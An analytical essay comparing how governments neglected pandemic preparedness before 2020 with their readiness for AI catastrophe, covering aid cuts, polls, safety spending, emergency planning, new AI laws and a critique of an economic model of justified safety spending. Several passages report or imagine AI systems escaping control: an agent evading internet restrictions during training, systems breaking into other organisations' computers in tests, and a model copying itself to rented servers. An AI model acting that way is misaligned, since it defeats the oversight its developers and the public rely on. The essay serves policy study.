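Both sides of the dispute would gain from a deal, but each wants a guarantee before it gives up what the other needs. This is not simple free-riding, in which each country waits for someone else to pay. The poorer countries have some reason for their distrust. In the recent mpox outbreaks, vaccines took about two years to reach affected low-income countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19.

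Meanwhile the United States, which has left the WHO, is offering individual countries health aid in exchange for pathogen data. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute told NPR that these deals could undermine the shared system.

### Money and institutions since 2020

Donors gave a lot of money during COVID-19, but much of it went to the emergency. ONE Data's *The troubling hidden trend in health aid* reports that health aid for everything except COVID-19 fell to a 13-year low in 2021.

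Total health aid fell once the emergency money stopped. In May 2026 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) warned that development aid was falling to levels not seen since 2009. Rai, in *World is more vulnerable to pandemics despite Covid-19 lessons, warns WHO*, specifies that this means health aid. According to the OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026), the main donor countries gave $17.6 billion directly to health programmes in 2024. The OECD expects the 2026 figure to be the lowest in almost two decades.

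Health aid is only a rough guide to preparedness, because preparedness has received a tiny share of it. Most of the rest pays for things like treating HIV and malaria, though the clinics and laboratories it funds are often the first to detect an outbreak. The cuts to health aid are also partly due to wider cuts in foreign aid. ISGlobal (2026) calculates that between 2023 and 2026 French aid will fall by about a third, German aid by more than 36 percent and British aid by 45 percent from recent peaks. But the OECD finds that donors have cut health aid the most deeply.

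The monitoring board is due to close in 2026 and has asked governments for a permanent, independent body to track pandemic risk. An earlier review, The Independent Panel's *The power to lead for a safer world* (2025), described the United Nations' 2023 declaration on pandemics as "important words, not enough material progress".

The United States has also dismantled some of what it built after 2020. The Biden administration opened a White House pandemic office in 2023 and restored the biosecurity directorate that John Bolton had broken up. The Straits Times' *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?* reports that the second Trump administration has left both vacant. The directorate's last head, Gerald Parker, resigned in mid-2025. The CDC has lost about 3,000 people, a quarter of its staff, according to their union. The administration withdrew the country from the WHO in January 2026 and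 cancelled 22 contracts, worth almost $500 million, for mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can produce faster than older kinds.

A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, denied that the country's capacity had diminished. He pointed to the response to an Ebola outbreak in central Africa, for which the government had sent money and supplies, flown Americans home and restricted travel. Those measures responded to an outbreak that had already begun, while the critics were mainly worried about the ability to prepare for one.

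Despite its cuts, the administration put $500 million into a project to develop vaccines against many strains of influenza and coronavirus at once, though some scientists doubt the method it chose. So some of the cuts reflect a dispute about which preparations work.

Britain has done more at home than abroad. It replaced Public Health England with the UK Health Security Agency in 2021. In autumn 2025 it held Exercise Pegasus, its first national pandemic exercise on that scale since Cygnus. Pegasus began when the virus emerged, so participants could rehearse the early weeks that Cygnus had skipped. But officials did not finish acting on most of the lessons of Cygnus, so an exercise is weak evidence of progress until the government carries out the resulting recommendations.

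### What has improved

Several changes since 2020 suggest that governments learned something from COVID-19. In 2022 donors set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to help poorer countries with surveillance, laboratories and health workers. Its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024, came to about $885 million, or about $440 million a year. This was more than twice the average annual aid for preparedness between 1990 and 2021, but only 3 percent of the extra $15 billion a year that the G20 panel had recommended.

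Amendments to the International Health Regulations, the rules that oblige countries to report dangerous outbreaks, took effect in September 2025. They added a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm than the one the WHO declared in January 2020. The United States rejected the amendments. Genomic surveillance, which reads a virus's genetic code to track how it changes, also spread quickly. The WHO reported that the share of countries able to sequence the coronavirus rose from 54 percent in March 2021 to 68 percent in January 2022.

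Some of these gains resemble the low-cost rules and busy institutions that lasted in Taiwan and South Korea. But sequencing needs trained staff and a steady supply of chemicals, so shrinking budgets could undo some of the progress. The monitoring board accepts that new initiatives have helped, but it thinks growing travel, ecological disruption and political division are offsetting their benefits.

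### Which explanations survive

Lack of experience does not work as a general explanation. Donors cut other health aid in 2021, when nobody had forgotten the pandemic, and the American cuts came only five years after it began. A weaker version is still plausible, in which people remember a disaster but stop treating it as urgent. The monitoring board sees this pattern in preparedness funding, which still depends on political attention. Fading urgency helps explain why funding falls after a crisis, but not why so much of the money spent during a crisis goes to relief.

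The preference for relief does explain that, and it fits the period since 2020 best. Donors paid for the emergency while other health work lost funding, and the White House defended its record by pointing to its response to Ebola. The preference also explains domestic spending. It explains the empty White House offices less well, because leaving a small office vacant saves a president very little, even if staffing it wins no votes.

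The shared benefit explains low spending on surveillance abroad, and perhaps some of the recent cuts in aid. It doesn't explain the loss of masks in France, which would mainly have protected people in France, and it doesn't easily explain the American withdrawal from the WHO. The United States contributed $1.3 billion to the WHO for 2022 and 2023, or about $650 million a year. If the country bears a quarter of the $500 billion expected annual loss from influenza pandemics, the contribution would pay for itself by reducing that American loss by about half a percent. On the narrower estimate of $80 billion, which counts only lost income, the reduction would need to be about 3 percent. The WHO might not achieve that, as the administration's complaints about its handling of COVID-19 imply, but then the disagreement is about whether the organisation works rather than who should pay for it.

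The best explanation for Britain's lack of a plan for quarantine and mass testing is still that it feared a different form of the hazard. The same kind of fear contributed to the American stockpile's focus on anthrax and smallpox. It explains little of what has happened since 2020, because many of the cuts have been to work that would help against almost any disease, such as tracking outbreaks. The next pandemic may be a harder test, especially if governments have prepared for another coronavirus and a different pathogen causes it.

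COVID-19 was a real threat, so the recent cuts can't be explained simply as punishment for a false alarm. But officials lost public support anyway. In surveys by KFF, a health research organisation, the share of Americans who trusted the CDC for information fell from 85 percent in March 2020 to 67 percent six months later, and to 47 percent in January 2026. Conflicting advice was one reason. Many people also thought the authorities had overreacted, for example by keeping schools closed. The latest part of the fall came under Robert F. Kennedy Jr, a health secretary whom many Americans distrust, so not all of it is due to the response in 2020. Still, officials can evidently lose support for disruptive measures even when the threat is real. Better testing and tracing might have made some of the closures unnecessary, but people who blame health agencies for the closures are unlikely to want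 to give those agencies more money.

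## AI catastrophe judged by the same tests

Public opinion about AI in 2026 resembles public opinion about pandemics before 2020. Many people say the danger is serious when asked, but few rank it among their main concerns. It is harder to judge whether governments are neglecting AI catastrophe in the same way, because they have passed some binding laws on AI but made few emergency plans, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the expected loss.

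### Fear of AI and its rank among other concerns

Films made AI catastrophe easy to picture decades ago. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a ship's computer kills most of the crew, and in *The Terminator* (1984), a military network starts a nuclear war. As with *Contagion*, their popularity shows only that audiences could imagine the event.

Polls give a better idea of how much people worry. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June 2026. Of these, 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed expected extinction but did not name AI as a top issue. About 2 percent expected extinction and named AI, so most of those who named it must have been worried about something other than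 extinction.

They were probably worried about work and privacy. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 63 percent of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56 percent said it hurts job creation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. General opinion of AI has also soured. In an NBC News survey, 57 percent of voters thought the costs of AI outweighed its benefits and 34 percent thought the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026). The share of adults under 30 who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 36 percent in 2025 to 47 percent in 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

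Some polling ranks AI higher. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* describes a survey by Blue Rose Research in which AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. This is compatible with Jain's 6 percent if voters rank all four issues well below the cost of living. The article attributes much of the concern about AI to the economy, so AI may be becoming an important political issue without AI catastrophe becoming one.

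Pew's polls on disease had a similar gap between calling something a major threat and ranking it first. The gap is stranger for AI, because anyone who firmly expected human extinction would presumably rank it above almost everything else. Many of the 27 percent may hold the belief loosely or expect extinction only in the distant future. Others may think voting won't help. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found widespread doubt that government policy would work.

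Experts have been blunter about AI than they were about pandemics. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers, signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An opinion column in The Progressive from April 2026 argues that governments have since pushed this warning aside. (Pandemics were an unfortunate model, since governments had treated them as a priority mainly on paper.)

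*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) collects other warnings from 2023. Paul Christiano, who later became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate committee that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. No such attack is publicly known, but Amodei had warned only that AI might make one possible. His September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on the pace of progress. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the pace needed controlling.

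Individual warnings may be unrepresentative. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. These answers make it hard to argue that only a fringe is worried, although they did not refer specifically to the next ten years, and researchers who build AI systems are not necessarily good at forecasting what society will do with them.

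### Spending on safety

Money is the simplest measure of preparation, but the figures for AI are poor. Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, searched grant databases and estimated that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI, according to *How much should we spend to avoid AI apocalypse?*, a *New York Times* column reprinted by DT Next. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of this was for data centres. Their 2025 spending was about 4,000 times McAleese's figure for 2024.

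That ratio probably exaggerates the neglect. A count of grants leaves out most of what AI companies pay their own safety researchers, as well as the budgets of public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models for dangerous abilities. Investment in data centres also doesn't measure how much safety work is worth doing. The test used for pandemics compares spending with expected loss, which could in principle be small even for a booming industry.

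McAleese's figure of $100 million is about half the average yearly aid for pandemic preparedness. Both figures are incomplete, so they support only the rough conclusion that very little money was dedicated to either hazard.

### Risk registers and emergency plans

British officials ranked pandemic influenza at the top of their risk register and still prepared badly for it, and they have not yet ranked an AI catastrophe. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) explains that the assessment behind the register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years. The assessment also treats AI as a chronic risk, which builds up slowly, rather than an acute one that could cause a sudden emergency.

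Lost jobs and the spread of false information do build up slowly, so there is a case for this classification, but it gives departments no AI emergency to plan for. The only remaining route to such planning is the National Capabilities Assessment, in which officials check whether the government could respond to a crisis, whatever caused it. In 2026 it covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues found that no department had the job of working out what an AI crisis would require.

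The United States had a similar gap in 2024, when Wasil and colleagues noted that the National Preparedness Report, a federal review of disaster readiness, did not cover risks from AI. They recommended an AI emergency unit, written plans with agreed triggers, regular drills and a hotline staffed by people who could recognise an AI emergency. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took up part of this by proposing to add AI to existing incident response plans.

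An example from Mengesha and colleagues shows why such plans are needed. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented servers. Somebody has to notice, and an agency has to take charge and have the legal power to make the servers' owner shut the model down. The column in The Progressive claims that no American body has this power. California requires companies to report an AI catastrophe within 15 days, but the column argues that no one in government could then do anything about it. This may be too sweeping, because presidents have broad emergency powers. But nobody has tried to use them this way, and an untested power is a poor basis for a response that might have to begin within hours.

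Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' own plans concentrate on prevention. A typical policy sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and which safeguards it must have before release. It covers in much less detail what the developer, its rivals, cloud companies and governments would do together if the safeguards failed. Britain's influenza planners made the opposite mistake by neglecting prevention.

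Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. Everyone benefits from a coordinated response, but a company that prepares for one bears the cost and gives up some freedom to decide later. He proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and agencies would record in advance how they would respond to imagined crises. A registry would be cheap compared with a stockpile, though companies might file vague plans to keep their options open.

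### How researchers scored governments' readiness

Two studies from 2026 tried to measure readiness systematically. The larger is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which covers 24 countries. For each country, researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the government had held an emergency exercise with an AI scenario since January 2024. They grouped the answers under 22 indicators and gave each indicator a tier from S (highest) to D. Each tier had fixed conditions, so a country could not offset a missing essential condition by meeting minor ones.

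For example, a country reached tier A for incident response if it met all of these conditions:

- It had an emergency plan that covered AI.
- It had held an exercise or dealt with a real AI incident.
- It had arrangements for agencies to work together, or evidence of a review or recovery after an incident.

The researchers describe tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". They did not add up the indicators or rank the countries.

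| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating AI standards | 16 |
| Monitoring AI risks | 16 |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | 10 |
| Sharing warnings and holding exercises with other countries | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Controlling how risky systems are deployed | 5 |

Two-thirds of the countries had stable arrangements for monitoring the risks, but well under half had them for responding. Governments were in a similar position before COVID-19, with plenty of warnings and too few ways to act on them.

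The scores don't measure how well any of these arrangements would work in a catastrophe. "AI incidents" include both fraud using fake videos and loss of control, so a government could qualify by preparing only for fraud. Like the Global Health Security Index, the study relies on public information, so it can miss weaknesses that governments hide. The researchers also recorded a "no" whenever they found no public evidence, so secretive governments with good plans may score too low. The writing group came mainly from Chinese institutions, and staff of AI companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent contributed or commented, although the study doesn't rank countries, which left little room to favour one.

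Mengesha and colleagues started from imagined crises instead of existing laws. They wrote 28 scenarios of four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and biological and cyber disasters involving AI. To avoid choosing only familiar scenarios, they varied features such as whether anyone intended the harm. They then listed 65 things a government might need to do, such as contain a model that is already in use.

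For each pairing of an action and a scenario, raters judged whether the scenario called for the action, whether a competent government could take it in time without having prepared, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored the action's effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. The raters were members of the team, and because the work was slow, they rated only 13 of the 65 actions, each at most twice.

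They judged that 12 of the 13 actions generally needed preparation in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a single gap might make the whole response fail. Existing institutions could handle more of the biological and cyber scenarios. The team holds these results tentatively, which is appropriate given how few people made the judgements. The ratings also assume a generic competent government, so they describe what a response would require, not what any particular country lacks.

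Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the priorities the team tried, from avoiding side effects to guarding against the worst case, which makes this a more useful finding. A government can start cheaply by deciding which agency would lead in each kind of crisis. American officials had not settled that for pandemics when they held the Crimson Contagion exercise in 2019.

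### Laws, pauses and agreements

The evidence against neglect is mostly recent. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents.

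A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes its reporting deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. The code also asks developers to estimate when they might build a model more dangerous than their highest existing risk tier, so that the authorities can prepare. No one asked respirator manufacturers for this kind of emergency planning before 2020.

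Europe has delayed other parts of the law. Mengesha and colleagues write that Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, has applied since 2 August 2026. But it concerns "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 may therefore have little practical effect until those duties apply.

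In the United States, the binding laws come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and penalize those that don't. Both are law, although the column in The Progressive calls them proposed bills. These laws may not last, since the Trump administration urged Congress in March 2026 to override state laws on AI.

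Even with a two-day deadline, a reporting law has limited value if the agency that receives the report can't identify the cause or stop the harm. Most countries in the World Internet Conference study lacked stable arrangements for responding.

Companies have also slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September one of its AI agents evaded restrictions on internet access during training. The company then said it would pause all other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*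 (2026).

These pauses delayed products worth a great deal of money, so they are stronger evidence of concern than a signed statement. But both companies acted after their systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. A pause after an incident resembles the emergency spending that follows an outbreak, and it is too early to know whether the caution will last. No one outside the companies could have forced them to stop. Anthropic had weakened its own commitment in February 2026, when, as Mengesha and colleagues note, it made any slowdown conditional on evidence of what its rivals were doing.

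The United States and China have taken a first step towards handling a crisis together. According to Axios, the American government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, with the next exchange due by November. The arrangement is a political commitment, unlike the legally binding International Health Regulations.

| Measure | Binding? | In force |
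|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | No | Since July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | From January 2027 |
| Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | No | August and September 2026 |
| US–China incident channel | No | Announced in September 2026 |

Governments have therefore not ignored AI catastrophe. The binding measures mostly require developers to assess and disclose risks, which costs governments little and, like South Korea's faster approval of tests, should be fairly easy to maintain. Governments have made less progress on emergency plans and exercises.

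### How much spending would be justified

Fan and colleagues estimated the expected annual loss from influenza by fitting a curve to past pandemics. Nobody can do this for AI, because no AI catastrophe has happened. Any estimate of how likely one is, or of how far spending could reduce the risk, is therefore a judgement.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, tried to estimate how much it is worth spending to prevent an AI catastrophe. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual GDP per person, about $85,000. If the risk falls within the next two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year to remove it could be worthwhile, even if the lives of future generations are given no value.

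This rough sum assumes that the money removes the entire risk. Jones drops that assumption in his full model, where the chance of extinction after spending x is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In his baseline case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade.

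The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if only a fifth of the risk is removable. It rises to 29.5 percent if the model also counts as many future people as are alive today. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs, including an initial risk from 0 to 2 percent. The average was 8.1 percent of GDP, and spending at least 1 percent was justified in about 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs, no spending was justified, mostly because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose, which are not based on data about how well safety work performs.

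The baseline result also looks too high on the model's own terms, at least in the version of March 2025. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The equation appears to measure the value of life in years of income but the spending in decades of income, which makes protection look ten times cheaper than it is. If both are in years, each level of spending requires a risk ten times as high:

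| Best spending, share of GDP per year | Ten-year risk required in Jones's model | Ten-year risk required with both in years |
|---|---|---|
| None | below 0.24% | below 2.4% |
| 1% | 0.26% | 2.6% |
| 8.3% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 15.8% | 1% | 10% |
| 23.2% | 2% | 20% |

(The figures for no spending and for 1 percent, and the whole last column, are new calculations that keep Jones's other baseline values.)

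In the abstract of the published version, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. With the correction, his baseline risk of 1 percent would justify no spending, while a ten-year risk of 5 percent would still justify spending 8.3 percent of GDP. Both estimates are within the range that serious people defend. The newspaper column's claim that actual spending was 0.03 percent of what Jones could justify is no more reliable than his estimate of justified spending.

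The case for a modest budget depends much less on the model. Suppose the United States spent an extra $1 billion a year for ten years. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by about three in a million. Jones's baseline implies a reduction of about one in a million, but that figure is based on an assumption about what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve. The first few billion would probably reduce the risk more per dollar, because they could go to the most promising research and to basic emergency planning. Nobody could measure a change that small, so even this case depends on judgement about which work is likely to help.

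## Whether the pandemic precedent fits AI

Writers who compare AI with pandemics seldom set out their argument in full. It has three steps:

1. Pandemics were frightening and foreseeable, yet governments neglected them before 2020.
2. AI catastrophe resembles a pandemic in the ways that led to the neglect.
3. So governments are more likely to neglect AI catastrophe than to overreact to it.

The first step holds if "frightening" means moderate worry, which is all the polls show. Most of the disagreement is about the second step. The third step needs a date, because many governments that did too little about COVID-19 in February 2020 had closed schools and borders by the end of March.

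### Those who draw the parallel

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a careful version of the argument in 2020. Some of her colleagues expected AI to improve gradually, which reassured them because society would have time to notice and correct problems. Krakovna replied that COVID-19 had offered the same advantages. Countries could have learned from SARS, and they had weeks of warning. But many wasted February instead of buying protective equipment and expanding testing, and in March some articles still dismissed the disease as no worse than flu. She concluded that gradual progress in AI might not be much safer than a sudden leap unless institutions improved.

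Taiwan and South Korea did learn from earlier outbreaks, so the failure was common but not universal. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if dangerous AI took years to arrive. He expected the causes of AI failures to stay much the same as systems grew more powerful, whereas the pandemic had created problems that recent epidemics had not. He also noted that AI researchers hope to stop anyone from building a dangerous system, so the fair comparison is with efforts to prevent pandemics from starting.

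Krakovna answered that planners could have predicted the shortage of protective equipment, and Shah accepted that governments had failed at familiar problems as well as new ones. The Crimson Contagion exercise had predicted this shortage, which supports her point. Shah's point about time is harder to dismiss, but extra time helps only if people use it. Britain had more than three years between Exercise Cygnus and COVID-19, and officials still had not finished acting on most of the exercise's lessons.

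Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the comparison more briefly in the text of a lecture he gave at Oxford in May 2026 (*Import AI 458*). Most of the lecture is about how quickly AI is improving, and he predicts that AI systems will be able to design their own successors by December 2028. Near the end he warns that people who ignore such progress will be "forced into reactivity", as societies were when they acted too late against the exponential growth of COVID-19.

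Delay is dangerous when growth is exponential. If infections double every three days, waiting two weeks multiplies them by about 25. But a rising score on AI tests does not necessarily mean rising harm. *Gândirea apocaliptică*, the Romanian news site Antena 3's account of a *New York Times* essay, reports that forecasters have done well in fields with clear rules, such as programming and mathematics, and badly outside them. A decade after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would end radiology as a profession, the United States has more radiologists than ever. Clark therefore needs a further argument to show that greater capability will bring greater danger.

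Clark's comparison also gives governments little guidance. In a pandemic the aim is obvious, because fewer infections mean fewer deaths. Clark thinks a coordinated global slowdown of AI would probably be good, but he does not expect one, and his own company is competing to develop the technology. He mainly asks people to take AI seriously before they have to.

The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman (not the Friedman who surveyed Americans about 100 risks) compared AI to the pandemic in September 2026, just before a summit between the American and Chinese presidents. He calls both COVID-19 and the September 11 attacks failures of imagination. With AI, he would rather raise a false alarm than repeat that failure. He wants the United States and China to work together to defend power grids, water systems and the internet, then agree on limits for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.

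American officials had imagined an event very similar to COVID-19 in Crimson Contagion, but they failed at practical work such as buying respirators and settling who was in charge. "Failure of imagination" is therefore a poor description of what went wrong. Friedman partly acknowledges this when he says that experts had prepared "in theory". He is more convincing when he quotes Dwight Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything, because people who have worked through a problem together adapt faster when events differ from the plan.

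He is willing to cry wolf, but he does not discuss the risk that people will stop listening before a real threat arrives. French officials believe something like this happened after 2009 and hurt their mask stockpile, and the evidence partly supports them.

Attention to AI catastrophe has already faded once. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), more than 30,000 people signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, and then "we moved on". That was in March. By September the subject was back in the headlines, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. This looks like the cycle of panic and neglect, except that no disaster started it.

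### Those who reject it

Some critics of AI alarm also use COVID-19 as a precedent, but they refer to a later part of the pandemic. Michael Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that rushed regulation is bad regulation and that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. He notes that Donald Trump and Lina Khan, a Democratic former head of the Federal Trade Commission, had both just said something similar. Lind's main reason is that "there is no 'one' AI". He sees AI as a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, communications and defence, so he would regulate those uses rather than the technology.

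Britain's experience could support Lind. Officials there planned in detail for one kind of pandemic and then faced another, and lawmakers who write detailed rules for one imagined AI disaster could make the same mistake. His proposal works less well for a catastrophe, because most of the law he relies on punishes companies after they have caused harm, and a company can pay no more than it owns. A system that copied itself onto other firms' servers would also not belong to any one sector.

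The Brownstone Institute, which campaigns against pandemic restrictions, makes the political side of the case in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*. It argues that states which act to prevent a catastrophe stop learning from their mistakes, because they can call their failures necessary and use security to justify secrecy. It cites COVID-19 as a reason to doubt that regulators would resist political pressure or give up powers they no longer needed. Many Americans came to share the institute's view that the authorities had overreacted.

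This is a serious warning about emergency powers, but it doesn't contradict the first step of the argument. Governments imposed the restrictions after neglecting preparedness for years, which had left them with few milder options. People who dislike rushed rules therefore have a reason to want governments to write rules before a crisis.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) draws on a longer history of alarms and doesn't mention pandemics. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Later alarms concerned Japan, China and terrorism. All of them subsided, and Mueller expects the alarm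 about AI to do the same.

He adds that today's forecasters have protected themselves better than Morgenthau did. If they say there is a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade, and it doesn't, they can claim to have been 90 percent right.

CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* makes a similar case with different examples, including a 1960s forecast of an age of famine. It also cites a pundit who warned in 2019 of a pandemic that would kill tens of millions, and compares that toll with the 7 million deaths from COVID-19 over three years.

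That last example counts against the argument it is meant to support. Seven million is the number of reported deaths, but the WHO estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit may have exaggerated the toll but was right that a pandemic was a serious danger, and a government that had dismissed the warning as a false alarm would have been badly unprepared. One of Mueller's examples has the same weakness. He is right that the next European war involved little poison gas, but that war killed tens of millions of people.

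A run of failed alarms is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that six alarms each had a 10 percent chance of coming true, independently of one another. The chance that none of them would is

0.9⁶ = 0.53,

or slightly better than even. Six disasters that didn't happen are therefore quite compatible with a 10 percent risk each time. Some of them may also have failed to happen because people took the alarm seriously. Mueller himself quotes with approval a newspaper's view that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to".

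He is right that one decade without a catastrophe would prove little. Someone who began by thinking a 10 percent risk and zero risk equally likely would, after that decade, still think there was a 47 percent chance that the risk had been 10 percent. But forecasters also make predictions that people can check sooner, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year. According to the essay that Antena 3 summarised, many of those were strangely accurate, though predictions about jobs and economic growth failed.

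Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists much the same predictions but is more careful about what the history shows. It suggests that a common social pattern may produce the predictions, but acknowledges that each has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately.

### Where AI differs from a pandemic

Pandemics recur, so researchers can estimate how often they will happen. For an influenza pandemic like the one in 1918, the high and low estimates that Fan and colleagues cite differ only by a factor of two. Forecasts for AI differ far more. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that one group of nine forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 percent. Another study, of 89 "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records) and other experts, put the chance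 of extinction from AI by the end of this century at 0.38 percent. The two questions differed, but that hardly explains an 80-fold difference in the answers.

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that such forecasts are guesses, coloured by what forecasters want to happen. In her book she takes the spread of the forecasts as a sign that "we are clueless". In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), a RAND Corporation researcher calls pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns", more so than AI doom.

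The lack of a base rate for AI catastrophe makes inaction more likely, because a finance ministry can easily turn down a funding request that comes with no agreed numbers. It also makes inaction easier to defend. Officials who let mask stocks run down were ignoring a risk that others had measured, whereas an official who does little about AI may honestly doubt that the risk exists.

Critics also complain that nobody has explained how the harm would occur. In early 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer opened a widely read essay about AI by asking readers to think back to February 2020. RealClearWorld (2026) objected that he described no mechanism of harm beyond lost jobs. Planners know how viruses kill people, so they can rehearse for a pandemic without knowing which virus will cause it.

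Some AI scenarios do specify how the catastrophe would happen, and one of the most common mechanisms is a pandemic. Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the 2025 forecast "AI 2027", in which a superintelligent system kills most of humanity with slow-acting biological weapons. He finds this far-fetched. But people could also misuse AI to design a pathogen. Disease surveillance, stores of protective equipment and the ability to make vaccines quickly would help against that too, so pandemic preparedness is part of the defence against this kind of AI catastrophe.

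A bigger difference is what precaution costs and who pays for it. Preparing for a pandemic mostly means buying supplies and paying staff. No company loses money when a government stockpiles masks, and French manufacturers gained from it. Preventing an AI catastrophe may mean restraining some of the world's most profitable companies. Talking Points Memo's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse* compares the present situation to offering private firms a trillion-dollar prize for building the first nuclear bomb, with no safety rules. It argues that the prize makes speed the overriding priority.

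Governments also have a stake in that prize. According to Friedman, his *New York Times* colleagues reported, citing sources close to Trump, that Trump dismissed warnings of extinction as a "hoax" because he feared that an AI slowdown would crash the stock market and cause a recession. The account is second-hand, but the motive is plausible. Governments neglected masks because nobody pushed hard enough for them, whereas some powerful people will push against AI precautions, which makes neglect more likely than the pandemic precedent alone would suggest.

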